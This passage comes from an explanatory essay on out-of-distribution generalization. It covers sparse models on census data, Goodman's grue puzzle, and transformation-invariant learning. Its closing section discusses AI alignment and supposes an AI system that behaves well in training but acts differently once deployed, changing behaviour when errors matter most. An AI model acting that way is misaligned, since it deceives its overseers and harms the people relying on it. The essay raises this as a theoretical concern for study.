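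The model was logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The team tried 17 penalty strengths, each on five random splits of the Californian data. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on the two income groups.

| Average number of active columns | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy in Texas |
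|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 84.2% | 83.3% |
| 101.6 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 310.8 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 603.6 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 671.8 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 701.8 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The extra columns did no harm in California. In Texas, accuracy peaked near 101 active columns and then fell by more than nine points, so a model with ten columns did better than one with 702. Models with more than about 100 active columns also used columns whose frequencies differed more between the two states.

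Aaronson and colleagues caution that this comparison does not verify the condition in their theorem. They compared the states one column at a time, but the theorem requires the states to agree on the joint distribution, and nobody knows which features the true rule uses.

The number of columns does not seem to fully explain the fall in accuracy in Texas. Most of the fall came after the number of active columns had passed 604. Between the two weakest penalties, that number rose only from 700.6 to 701.8, yet accuracy fell by another 1.7 points. The penalty also keeps the remaining weights small. Large, badly estimated weights on columns that are rare in California but common in Texas, perhaps including some birthplaces, could greatly reduce accuracy in Texas. Choosing the penalty by accuracy on held-out Californians would have kept about 449 columns and given 86.2% accuracy in Texas, only 0.6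 points below the best result. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using some penalty than for using as few columns as possible.

Other studies of similar data suggest the opposite. Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models trained on all available features with models trained only on features that causally influence the outcome. In all 16 prediction tasks, the models trained on all features were more accurate on both the original population and a new one. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the causal features had shifted, meaning that their relation to the outcome differed between populations, while some non-causal features stayed stable and helped.

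Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame *hidden confounders*, unrecorded variables that influence both the features and the outcome. Whether a household receives food stamps, for example, depends partly on its state's eligibility rules. In their simulation, the outcome rises with a feature within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that the outcome falls. Adding a feature that carries information about the hidden variable improves predictions in new environments.

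These results do not contradict the theorem, because the penalty in the income experiment kept columns that predicted income, whether or not they caused it. Dropping a useful feature raises τ and λ, which can outweigh the benefit of a smaller shift. If a feature is a proxy for an unrecorded variable, the best available rule f* will use it, so A will contain it too.

### The two conditions nobody can check

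An engineer with unlabelled test messages can check whether the chosen filter's three features have kept their joint distribution, since there are only eight combinations to count. The engineer cannot check the true filter's features directly, because they are unknown. Instead, the engineer can search the 43 billion candidates for another consistent filter that often disagrees with the chosen one on the test messages, as in the learner of Klivans and colleagues that may reject a whole test set. If there is none, the chosen filter is safe. If there is one, the engineer must rely on the preference for few features or obtain some test labels.

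Goodman's objection applies here too. Suppose the data record a gem's type as e before 2030 and as 1 − e afterwards. The grue rule then needs only the recorded type, while the green rule also needs the date. The theorem remains true, but a learner that prefers sparse rules will now pick grue. Subspace juntas do not help, because the recorded type is not a weighted sum of t and e. Aaronson and colleagues concede the same point about photographs, where the learner would return x XOR y if its way of writing rules made that the natural choice.

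They assume that the world has distinguished features, and others have tried to explain where these come from. Goodman appealed to *entrenchment*, meaning that we prefer "green" because people have used it, or words that pick out the same things, in many more past predictions than "grue". This describes our habit but does not show that it will keep working. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) traces the habit to evolution, since recognising green things, but not grue ones, was useful to our ancestors. Neural networks have no such evolutionary history, and some of the features they rely on are incomprehensible to people.

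Scorzato looks for the difference in measurement. A single direct measurement gives a central value and one unbroken range of error around it. One thermometer reading, for example, does not put a room at "either 20 or 30 degrees, give or take one". Suppose someone measures the colour of an emerald at about midnight on 1 January 2030, with a small uncertainty about the time. The result is one small region in terms of green and blue, but two separate regions in terms of grue and bleen, because the stone is grue if the true time is just before midnight and bleen if it is just after.

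A "grue meter" would therefore have to report a wider range and lose accuracy, or the theory would have to add a new measurable quantity and become more complicated. Scorzato accepts that requiring unbroken ranges is not enough, since a simple rule with a long list of exceptions can meet that requirement, and so combines it with a measure of how long a theory's assumptions are. The combination breaks the symmetry between green and grue, but Scorzato does not claim that it makes predictions about green emeralds more likely to come true.

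This gives a reason to treat the quantities that a sensor measures as the basic features in machine learning. That works for a census form but not for photographs, because a camera measures pixels and no rule that uses only three pixels can tell a cat from a dog. In the cat-and-dog example, "cat or dog" was one of the features, but in practice a network would have to learn that feature from the same photographs in which the top-left pixel was always red.

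### Shifts given as a list of transformations

An engineer who knows which changes are harmless can put that knowledge into the training data. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, describe a shift as a transformation T of the inputs that leaves the labels as they are. For example, T might rotate a photograph or paste a message twice. The test distribution Q is then the distribution of T(x) when x comes from P. Given a list of M possible transformations, the learner picks the rule whose worst error over the list is smallest on the transformed training sample:

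choose h in H to minimise the maximum over T of (1/n) × (number of examples with h(T(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ).

The sample size in their theorem depends on the VC dimension of the class that contains every rule combined with every transformation. For a finite list of M transformations, this is at most the VC dimension of H plus ln M, up to constant factors. Learning M unrelated distributions would take a number of examples proportional to M, but here the engineer can make M versions of every message without collecting more.

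For a finite class, the cost is even smaller. The |H| + 1 misleading events from the case where every rule makes errors become |H| + M, because the best rule may now look worse than it is under any of the M transformations. The worst-case risk of the chosen rule is therefore within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

n = 2 ln((|H| + M)/δ) / ε².

For the 2^20 message filters and 1,000 transformations, this is about 337,000 messages at ε = 1%, which is the same, to the nearest thousand, as with no transformations. In the cat-and-dog example, adding a copy of each training photograph with a yellow pixel and the same label eliminates the XOR rule.

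An infinite list of transformations can require no extra examples or a great many. If every rule in the class begins with an arbitrary linear step, as in most neural networks, applying a linear transformation to the input first gives another rule in the class. Rotating or masking images therefore adds nothing to the VC dimension. But Montasser and colleagues also construct classes of VC dimension 1 where the choice of transformations can make the number of examples needed arbitrarily large for any learner that must return a rule from H.

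An overly ambitious list of transformations can also lead the learner to choose a poor rule. Suppose one rule errs on 1% of inputs under two transformations and 49% under a third, while another errs on 49% under all three. Both have a worst error of 49%, so the learner may return the second rule. Montasser and colleagues suggest picking a rule with low error under as many transformations as possible, and prove a guarantee for that goal as well.

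Under mild conditions, any distribution of numerical inputs can be transformed into any other. Nearly all the information is therefore in which transformations are listed and in the claim that they leave labels unchanged. This claim does not solve Goodman's puzzle, because anyone who says that a gem's colour does not depend on when it is examined has already ruled out grue.

### Training and use

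One reason Aaronson and colleagues give for returning to this old question is AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend. In his talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson presents their work as part of a wider project to apply theoretical computer science to alignment. A system that behaved well throughout training but differently in use would resemble the grue rule, with the end of training in place of 2030.

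A preference for sparse rules counts against such a system, because it has to use some feature that indicates training is over. But the penalty may be small. If the rules in the class already use many features, allowing one more out of a million adds at most 13.8 to the natural logarithm of the number of feature sets, and the rule may already use that feature. A theory that didn't assume equal distributions would not remove the worry either. Wrong answers have consequences in use that they did not have in training, and a system that can tell use from training may change its behaviour exactly when an error would do the most harm.
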